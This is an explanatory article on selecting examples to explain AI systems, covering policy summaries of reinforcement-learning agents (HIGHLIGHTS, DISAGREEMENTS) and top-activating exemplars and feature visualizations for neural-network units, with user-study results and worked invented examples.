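# Policy summaries and dataset exemplars: explaining agents and network features through selected examples

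## How a few selected examples are used to explain an agent or a feature

A policy summary is a small set of situations, or short clips, that shows how a trained agent behaves overall. A dataset exemplar is an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, that strongly activates one neuron or learned feature in a neural network. Policy summaries come from explainable reinforcement learning, the study of why trained agents act as they do, while exemplars come from interpretability, the study of the internals of networks. Researchers in both fields follow nearly the same procedure. They collect many examples, score each one, keep a handful with high scores, and let a person generalize from those.

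### States, actions and policies

*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) suggests robot vacuums as an ideal application for testing summaries of this kind. At any moment, the vacuum is in some state, which includes its position, battery level and sensor readings. It can take a few actions, such as driving forward, turning left or right, or returning to the charging dock. After each action, it enters a new state and receives a reward, a number its designers assigned to outcomes, perhaps +1 for cleaning a patch of dust and −50 for running out of battery. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A rollout is a recorded run, here the list of states and actions from one trip around the apartment.

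The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the total future reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. Suppose the vacuum is in the far bedroom with its battery at 8%. Heading for the dock might have a Q-value of 20, because a charged vacuum can go on cleaning, while driving forward might have a Q-value of −45. In the middle of an open carpet with a full battery, all four actions might have Q-values of about 30.

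Many agents learn these numbers by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes, the agent starts with guesses and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. So an agent's Q-values are estimates that can be very inaccurate in states the agent rarely visited in training.

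Nobody can review what an agent does in every state. A self-driving car's state combines speed, weather, road conditions and distances with readings from cameras, lidar and radar, and even an experienced driver has never thought about most of the combinations. Watching a rollout from the beginning doesn't help much, since the viewer may spend an hour looking at a car stuck in traffic. A policy summary is meant to show the agent's general behavior in advance, rather than explain one decision after the fact. Of the more than 250 papers in his survey, Saulières counts 29 on policy summaries. Thirteen of those show sequences of states and actions, and eight show single critical states. The rest measure how much each input matters to the policy, or compare two policies.

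### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes it through a simple function. The result is one number, the neuron's activation for that input. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. This can work because only a few of the concepts are present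 in any one input. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large set of such directions. Its encoder takes the activation vector *h* of the model under study and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

For each feature, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has a row of learned weights and $b_{\text{enc}}$ has a learned offset. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. If a feature's row multiplied by *h* gives 3.2 and its offset is −1, its activation is 2.2. If the product is 0.4, the sum is −0.6 and the feature is off. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as $\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training favors accurate copies that use few active features. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), typically fewer than 1% of features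 are active on any given input.

This training doesn't name features, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate each one. In two examples from Kim and colleagues, a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" looks like mathematics, and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" looks like misspelling. They put the usual size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million per model. With so many features, people usually give the top examples, still chosen by the same kind of selection, to a language model and ask it for a short description.

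### The common form

Both methods start from a pool *D*, such as every state in fifty rollouts or every sentence in a dataset. A selection score *s(x)* assigns a number to each item *x*. The basic rule is to show the reader the *k* items with the highest scores, where *k* is the budget. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) formally states the agent version as choosing *k* pairs of a state and the action taken there. It also allows the reverse problem of finding the smallest set that meets some guarantee, such as covering the different regions of the state space.

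Most methods also apply a diversity rule, so that near-copies of the same moment don't fill the selection, and include context around each example. A single frame of a braking car doesn't show whether the car stopped in time, so a policy summary usually shows a few seconds on either side. A word that activates a feature is similarly hard to interpret without the text before it.

For agents, the best-known score is state importance. With *s* now standing for a state, it is the gap between the best and the worst action available:

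$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For the vacuum in the far bedroom, this score is 20 − (−45) = 65, and on the open carpet it is close to zero. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the score to pick out the key moments of Pac-Man agents. They explain it with the example of a driver. Missing a highway exit can mean a long delay, so the state before the exit is important, whereas in a city the next turn is often about as good as this one. They also acknowledge that the score works less well when there are many possible actions, because it depends on the worst one, which the agent may never consider. For example, a driving agent can nearly always steer into a wall, so nearly every street looks important if that counts as an option.

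For neurons and features, the score is the activation. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) defines the top example for a direction *v* as the item whose activation vector has the largest dot product with *v*. This definition covers both neurons and features, because a neuron is the special case where *v* points along a single axis.

Amir and colleagues suggest other ways to choose states, such as taking into account how likely a state is to occur or picking states where two agents would act differently. They also discuss choosing the examples from which a learning algorithm could best reconstruct the policy. Researchers sometimes include lower-ranked examples too. For SAE features, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, each with up to 32 preceding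 tokens (words or pieces of words) as context.

Of the two main scores, importance measures consequences as the agent estimates them, and activation measures how strongly one part of a network responds, whether or not anything depends on that response.

### Eight states of an invented driving agent

The agent and all the numbers in this example are invented. The agent can keep its speed, brake, or steer left, and it takes the action with the highest Q-value. The last column gives the activation of one neuron in the agent's network.

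| | State | Q: keep speed | Q: brake | Q: steer left | Action | I(s) | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian steps out, daylight | −90 | 8 | −20 | brake | 98 | 0.1 |
| B | Gray car cuts in, daylight | −70 | 7 | −15 | brake | 77 | 0.2 |
| C | Stop sign, empty crossing | −12 | 6 | −14 | brake | 20 | 5.2 |
| D | Stop sign, white van crossing | −30 | 6 | −25 | brake | 36 | 4.8 |
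| E | Red billboard beside an open road | 10 | 8 | 5 | keep speed | 5 | 3.1 |
| F | Red van parked at the curb | 9 | 7 | 2 | keep speed | 7 | 2.7 |
| G | Stop sign covered in snow | 9 | 8 | 4 | keep speed | 5 | 0.3 |
| H | Pedestrian steps out, night | 9 | 7 | 3 | keep speed | 6 | 0.0 |

If the summary can show only two states, selecting by importance gives A and B. The reader watches the car brake for a pedestrian and then for another car, and concludes that it brakes when something gets in its way. That conclusion is wrong, because in state H the car keeps driving toward a person.

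H ranks sixth of eight, well outside the summary, because the agent's estimates for the three actions there are nearly the same. If keeping speed had its proper value in H, say −90, then I(H) would be 97 and H would take B's place. Amir and Amir raise the general problem that importance comes from the agent's own Q-values, so a poor agent may not recognize the states that people would care about most. Because I(s) selects states where the agent estimates that a lot is at stake, it is seriously limited as a way to find blind spots, which may be states where the agent estimates that nothing is at stake.

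What the reader predicts about H also depends on how the reader generalizes. Amir and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways. A person might infer the agent's goal from the clips ("it avoids collisions") and expect it to brake at night too. Or a person might learn a direct link from situations to actions ("in daylight, when something enters the lane, it brakes") and have no firm opinion about what it does at night. Nobody knows in advance which a given person will do. In experiments where algorithms stood in for people, the same researchers found that the learner often got the policy wrong when the examples were picked by a method that assumed a different way of learning.

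Selecting by activation picks C and D from the same pool, and those two states alone suggest a stop-sign neuron. "Red things" fits all eight states better, because the neuron is also fairly active on a red billboard and a red van, and almost inactive on a stop sign under snow.

Bricken and colleagues make this kind of check precise with two measures. Specificity is how often the proposed concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. If any activation above 1 counts as active, the neuron is active in four states. Two of them contain a stop sign, so the specificity of the stop-sign reading is 50%. The neuron is active in two of the three states that contain a stop sign, so the sensitivity is 67%. "Visible red object" gets 100% on both measures, but eight states are far too few to confirm this reading. The neuron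 could be responding to large flat red surfaces, for instance.

Even a correct label wouldn't show how the neuron affects the agent's choices. The agent keeps its speed in E and F while the neuron is clearly active, so that activity isn't enough to make the car brake. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that, in general, top-activating examples give a correlational explanation, not a causal one. To find the neuron's effect, someone would have to change its activation and see whether the agent chooses differently.

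A diversity rule helps with only one of these two mistakes. Suppose the second example must be of a different type from the first. When examples are ranked by activation, the second pick becomes the red billboard, which casts doubt on the stop-sign explanation. When they are ranked by importance, the second pick becomes D, another scene in which the car behaves well. The rule can bring in a state ranked slightly lower, but H ranks too low to be picked.

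### Interpretability illusions

An interpretability illusion is a clear and convincing interpretation that fails on inputs other than those it was drawn from. The term comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found the illusion in BERT, a 2018 language model, where one neuron seemed to be about song titles in one dataset and historical events in another. The word "convincing" matters because a reader who can't make sense of the top examples has at least had a warning, whereas the reader of C and D has had none.

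There are three separate ways to end up with one, and they call for different repairs.

The pool may not contain the most revealing example. If all the rollouts come from daytime drives, H is not in *D*, and no choice of score or budget will select it. Text has the same problem, because any ordinary dataset covers a narrow range of the sentences people could write. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

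The scoring rule can also leave out an informative example that is in the pool, as happened with E and F above. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when people read only their top examples, and that the mixture of meanings shows up at lower activations. For their own ratings, they therefore divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Examples at the extreme can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the score. BERT places sentences on similar topics close together, so the ten sentences furthest along some direction may share a topic that has little to do with that direction.

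The last possibility is that the reader sees a pattern that isn't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked for this by mixing in sets of ten random sentences without telling the annotators which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%. This mistake is easier to make with few examples. C and D both show a stop sign and a crossing, so the reader can't tell from those two pictures which one matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that people tend to project familiar concepts onto networks that may be using unfamiliar ones, and that top examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. Random sets are an easy control, as is asking the reader to predict new cases before seeing the answer.

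A reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether selected examples have misled them. When Amir and Amir asked people to pick the better of two agents from summaries, participants' confidence did not reliably track their accuracy. Amir and Amir guess that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

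## Pac-Man agents summarized by their most important moments

Amir and Amir's 2018 method, HIGHLIGHTS, builds its summary while the agent plays. They tested it on a version of Pac-Man in which a small pellet earns 10 points, a power pellet 50, and a ghost 200. Eating a power pellet lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time. The ghosts chase Pac-Man 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. Pac-Man has at most four moves to choose from, which suits the method's measure of importance, the gap between the best and worst Q-values. Importance is high when a ghost is very close, or when Pac-Man has a chance to eat a power pellet or a ghost.

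### How the algorithm picks five clips

The program runs 50 simulated games and keeps two lists. One is a running record of the last 40 states and the actions taken in them. The other is the summary itself, a queue with room for five clips, each stored with the importance of the state that earned it a place. After every move, the program does the following:

1. It adds the current state and action to the running record and drops the oldest pair if the record already holds 40.
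2. It computes the importance of the current state from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the queue has a free place, or if the new state is more important than the least important one in the queue, the new state gets a place. When the queue is full, the least important clip is deleted to make room.
4. Ten moves later, it copies the running record into that place. The clip therefore has 29 states leading up to the important one, the important state, and ten states after it.
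5. It considers no other state until 50 moves after the last one it chose, so that clips don't overlap.

Suppose the five clips have importances of 12, 30, 41, 55 and 70 (invented numbers), and the agent reaches a state with importance 48. The program replaces the clip at 12, and a later state now needs an importance above 30 to be included. But if the agent reaches a state with importance 95 only 20 moves later, the program ignores it because the gap hasn't ended. A program that searched finished recordings could avoid missing such states, and Amir and Amir note that the method is easy to adapt that way. They chose to select clips during play because it takes less time and memory and the same procedure can run while the agent is still learning.

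The five most important moments of 50 games might all be narrow escapes from ghosts. To avoid this repetition, Amir and Amir made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that changes the comparison in step 3. It compares the new state only with the most similar state in the summary, measured for example by the distance between their feature vectors. If the new state is more important, its clip replaces that state's clip.

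Suppose the queue holds four ghost escapes with importances of 90, 88, 85 and 84, and one power pellet with an importance of 40. The agent then makes a fifth escape with an importance of 86. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet with the new escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the old escape it most resembles, so the power pellet stays.

This rule preserves variety better than it adds it. If all five places in the summary already hold escapes when the agent reaches the power pellet, the most similar clip is still an escape with an importance above 80, so the pellet clip is left out. The summary can therefore depend on the order in which the agent encountered different situations.

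### Choosing the better of two agents

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points per game, so any comparison between two of them had a correct answer. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf. The clips didn't show the score, and participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

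In the first experiment, 40 participants compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS and two simpler kinds of summary. "First" showed the first five clips of the agent's play, as if the participant had watched from the start until time ran out. "Random" showed five clips drawn at random. In the second experiment, 48 participants saw HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and Random summaries. Each participant used all three methods in their experiment.

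Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct choice between two methods. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against First | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against Random | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against Random | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against Random | 48 | 5.15 |
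| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair of agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

For example, if people were right 60% of the time with Random summaries, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

The 12.09 is impressive mostly because First did so badly. Random is a stronger baseline, and in the first experiment HIGHLIGHTS beat it significantly only when people compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode one. Amir and Amir think the 200- and 400-episode agents were too similar to tell apart from any summary, and the 200- and 2,000-episode agents were different enough that random clips sufficed. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat Random across all three pairs.

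Diversity helped on the hardest pair, the 200- and 400-episode agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS did not differ significantly on the other two pairs. Participants' written explanations suggest why diversity helped. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weaker agent included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man, the summary of the stronger agent showed Pac-Man eating ghosts, and many participants mentioned one or the other.

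Much of this result may therefore depend on one or two clips. The responses of 48 participants are reasonable evidence of how people respond to those clips, but there were only three agents, and another pair might not have produced such a revealing moment. People also did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on this pair than in the first experiment, which makes the variant look better by comparison, although the difference was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments.

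### What misled the viewers

The First summaries were particularly misleading for the 200- and 2,000-episode agents, which should have been the easiest pair to compare. One participant wrote that the best agent "made some risky turns which will end his play before Player A". Amir and Amir guess that this agent took more risks early in the game. Its main skill was luring ghosts and then eating them, which the opening clips didn't show. Other participants judged an agent by how much of the maze it had cleared, which depends partly on how late in the game the clip comes.

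Participants' confidence did not help identify these mistakes. In both experiments, people comparing the 400- and 2,000-episode agents were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random, but no more confident. On the easiest pair of agents, people were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate.

Participants also tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS summaries as more helpful than First and Random ones, but the preference was statistically significant only for the 2,000-episode agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents may have had so few skills to show that any five clips would look much the same, or that their Q-values may have been less accurate, which led to worse moments being selected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. To reduce the effect of inaccurate Q-values, they suggest combining the importance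 scores of several agents, so that the selection doesn't depend on just one. They also want summaries to show how likely each situation is, because participants sometimes based their choice on one specific event.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of moments matters by comparing 11 ways of selecting clips. They used Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. Their best agent reached level 4.6 on average. A second agent detected cars from too far away, crossed the road too cautiously, and averaged level 2.0. They penalized a third agent so heavily for falling in the river that it never got past level 1. After watching clips of all three, the 77 participants included in the analysis rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed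 help.

Sequeira and Gervasio then measured how far people's comparison of the three agents was from the truth, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. They used the levels reached as the true measure of an agent's ability and the lives lost per game as the true measure of its need for help.

| Clips shown | Error on ability | Error on needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
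| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Only the agent's worst situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Clips that showed people one thing accurately badly misled them about the other. Mixing the two extremes fixed this, but mixing all six types did not, and it left people with the lowest confidence of any method. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that so much variety confused them. They didn't include the HIGHLIGHTS score among the 11 methods, so we don't know where it would rank, but their results are a reason to doubt that any single score is enough. Even with the better mixtures, viewers didn't see what was wrong with the third agent. They thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs.

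### Different agents with similar summaries

HIGHLIGHTS summaries can also make it hard to compare two good agents. Both agents have probably learned that the same situations are dangerous, and probably act correctly in them. Since HIGHLIGHTS picks those situations for each agent separately, the two summaries can look nearly identical even if the agents behave very differently the rest of the time. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer still can't tell what one agent would have done in the other's place. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, proposed selecting the states where the two agents would act differently.

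The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm has one agent, the Leader, play the game, and in every state it checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. When the two actions differ, the algorithm lets the Disagreer take over for a few steps (five in Frogger), records what happens, and returns the game to the state where they disagreed. The Leader then continues until the next disagreement. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game come up.

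This can produce a very large number of disagreements, many of them trivial. A car that overtakes on the left and one that overtakes on the right may end up in the same place a few seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by where they lead:

$$\text{Importance} = \big|\,V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\,\big|$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach *h* steps after they split. *V* is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents value the Leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. For the two ways of overtaking, it would be close to zero. A disagreement ranks highest when both agents consider the same final state good and the other bad.

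In the first of two studies, 74 people compared three reasonably good Frogger agents, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better agent, even when one scored twice as much as the other. Their explanations often called the best agent indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to one clip of its frog hopping back and forth between logs. This happened even though their version of HIGHLIGHTS used the gap between the best and second-best actions, which avoids the problem of absurd worst actions. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs, but they were no more confident.

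The comparison isn't quite fair because the two methods also differ in layout. DISAGREEMENTS summaries show both agents on the same screen, starting from the same state, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers saw a separate video of each agent. Some of the improvement could come from this difference rather than from the choice of states.

The second study's results were less clear. Its 45 participants watched agents driving on a highway and judged which one gave more priority to, for example, keeping its distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents, mostly because HIGHLIGHTS did badly on one question. All the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane, the lane the other agent preferred. On a question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly. Its clips happened to show a cautious agent driving fast with no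 other cars in its lane. Each summary had only five clips, so either method can give the wrong impression by chance.

Disagreements also can't reveal a fault that both agents have. If neither car brakes for a pedestrian at night, the algorithm records no disagreement.

### Judging updates, taking over and finding faults

Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as a baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos. Other recent studies have given viewers more practical tasks than picking the better of two finished agents.

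One such job is deciding whether an update made an agent better or worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that collects colored balls on a small board with lava. After each round, the system picked a new policy from a set the researchers had trained in advance, choosing the one that best matched the person's corrections so far. One group only received a notice of the update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on the group, they saw the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

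When an update was harmful overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected were right only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is probably because the system had chosen the update to fit corrections that included those made on that board, so the update tended to look good there. In the group that received only a notice, updates improved the score on the corrected board 74% of the time, but improved the average over 18 boards only 65% of the time. People who saw the corrected board were better at judging whether a helpful update had helped on that particular board. They were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the biggest difference.

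Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the familiar board gave higher ratings for how well it showed the effect of their feedback. A designer who relied on user ratings could easily choose the demonstration that hides harmful updates.

Solomon and colleagues used the game's true scoring rule to find the board with the biggest difference. Anyone who has that rule can also calculate which policy is better without asking a viewer. So the 72.7% shows how much a good choice of demonstration can help, but this way of choosing wouldn't work for a household robot whose owner's preferences nobody has written down. DISAGREEMENTS doesn't need the true scoring rule because it uses the agents' own estimates, which may be wrong.

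Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, looked at when a person should stop a driving agent and take the wheel. They score a whole summary at once, by how well a simple model trained on it can predict the agent's actions elsewhere:

$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in \tilde{D}} \log P_S(a \mid s)$$

$\tilde{D}$ is a set of recorded states and actions kept out of the summary, and $P_S(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model trained on summary *S* assigns to the action the agent took. There are too many possible summaries to try them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines runs from the better ones.

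Menkes and colleagues built an agent that drove well in three lanes but could only accelerate, or only brake, in the leftmost one. After watching a five-episode summary, participants saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen a high-scoring summary chose better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (160 participants, p = 0.02). No group saw random or HIGHLIGHTS clips, so it isn't known whether the score works better than those simpler methods. The score also weights every recorded state equally, although Menkes and colleagues argue that an agent's behavior on an empty road is common and has little to do with when to take over.

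In the pilot study, people had to recognize an agent from its summary. When the clips included a collision, they tended to match the summary to other scenes with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or how it changed lanes. This is a problem for any method that looks for high-stakes moments, because it is likely to select crashes.

A fixed set of clips can frustrate a developer who needs to find the cause of a fault. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 13 graduate students tried to find what made a car start trying to hit other cars. The car did this after it was in the second lane with another car just below it on the screen. Five students could page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in order of importance. The other eight used ASQ-IT, a tool that finds clips matching a description, such as "starts in lane 2, above another car".

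Four of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV included the correct trigger among their first guesses, but only one gave it as the final answer. The other three switched to something broader that was only partly right. With ASQ-IT, two of eight students included the correct trigger at first, and four gave it as their final answer. These groups are too small to compare statistically. Students complained that the ranked clips often showed the moments close to a crash but not the event that caused it. They also had no way to request clips of the car behaving normally in the suspected situation, which they needed to rule out a guess. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence."

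## Image classifier features explained by natural and synthetic images

The clips in a policy summary must come from runs the agent made. With an image classifier, researchers can also create an example by searching for the pixel values that most activate a chosen unit.

Most of this work uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector outputs a grid of numbers, one per position, called a channel or feature map. In the experiments below, a unit is usually one channel, and its activation is the average over the grid. The most commonly studied network is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled pictures.

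### Finding an image or making one

To find natural exemplars, researchers run a large set of photographs through the network and rank them by the unit's activation. To make a synthetic one, they start from random noise, calculate how each pixel affects the activation, and nudge every pixel in the direction that raises it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write this step as

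$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where *x* is the image, *f(x)* is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. They repeat it 1,000 times. Training a network works in much the same way, except that here the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. The procedure's usual name is feature visualization.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that synthesizing images separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with dogs. Photographs of a dog's eyes nearly always include the rest of its face, so if a unit responds only to the eyes, its top photographs will suggest that it responds to dog faces. A synthetic image need not include the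 rest of the face if it doesn't raise the activation.

The plain procedure produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this, such as penalizing fine detail, or shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. Other researchers search only among pictures that a trained image generator can produce. These constraints make the results more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell which parts of an image came from the unit and which from the constraints. Even with these constraints, synthesis failed on a network trained to play CoinRun.

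Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a ranked set of photographs has the advantage of including moderate activations as well as extreme ones, whereas synthesis normally gives only an extreme. In their example, one synthetic image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they made several images, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, which pointed to fur instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur.

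### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each kind of image helps people predict what activates a unit. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one InceptionV1 unit, typically nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either all photographs or all synthetic. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

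The first experiment used 45 units and had 10 participants, all familiar with CNNs. The second used 80 units and had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people. It also varied how many reference images people saw.

| Reference images | Participants | Correct with natural | Correct with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 91% | 72% |
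| One strongest only | 23 | 73% | 65% |

The photographs were supposed to be a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat. In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. With no reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, defines an explanation's utility as how much it improves people's prediction accuracy compared with no explanation. By that measure, the synthetic images had a utility of about 30 percentage points and the photographs about 40.

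A single reference image helped much less. Someone who recognized the right answer in 30% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 65%. This matters because publications often show just one synthetic image per unit.

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. They also compared randomly chosen units with nine hand-picked ones, most of which Olah and colleagues had presented as particularly interpretable. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference wasn't significant for either kind of image. This gives some reassurance that the published examples aren't wildly unrepresentative, although an experiment with nine such units and 10 participants could easily miss a moderate difference.

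One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. A participant might match them by their general look without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of an explanation is to predict how the network treats natural images. That is a good defense of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the participants who answered correctly understood the unit.

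The choice of test images is a bigger limitation. Every strongly activating test photograph ranked among the top 110 of 50,000 and was paired with one from the opposite extreme. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could reach. But if a unit is polysemantic, people could score 92% while understanding only the meaning that dominates its top photographs.

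### Less extreme photographs and larger networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with less extreme test photographs. They used two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million images, and left the reference images unchanged. In the first harder version, the strongly activating photograph activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs did (the 99th percentile). Even so, accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. With natural references, it fell further at the 95th percentile and again at the 85th. The units that people found easy in the original task were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder versions.

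This test might be unfair if the most extreme photographs formed a separate group, in which the unit behaved differently from the rest of its range. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. The unit's meaning could still change gradually across a smooth distribution, which would be another reason not to generalize from the top exemplars. In either case, the 92% accurately measures how well people can match extremes to extremes, but it is a poor guide to how well they understand the unit.

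The same study tested whether newer, larger networks have units that are easier to interpret. It compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. On the easy version of the task, people got about 80% right with natural exemplars for every model, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with them. The researchers didn't use synthetic images for vision transformers, a newer kind of network, because they weren't convinced by the existing method for generating them. A ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input produced better synthetic images than the ordinary version, but these were still less helpful than photographs.

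Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, which is a strong incentive to automate the testing. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes scores for how clearly a set of exemplars shares a common theme and whether the set contains several distinct meanings. Its user studies compare the scores with human judgments. A program could compute these scores for every unit, but a high clarity score doesn't rule out an interpretability illusion.

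### Does a synthetic image show the cause?

Borowski's task didn't directly test the main argument for synthesis, because people can pick the right photograph by relying on something that merely accompanies the cause of the activation. So in 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task about the effect of changing an image. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

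Each of five groups had 50 participants and saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, mixed with synthetic images, or blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

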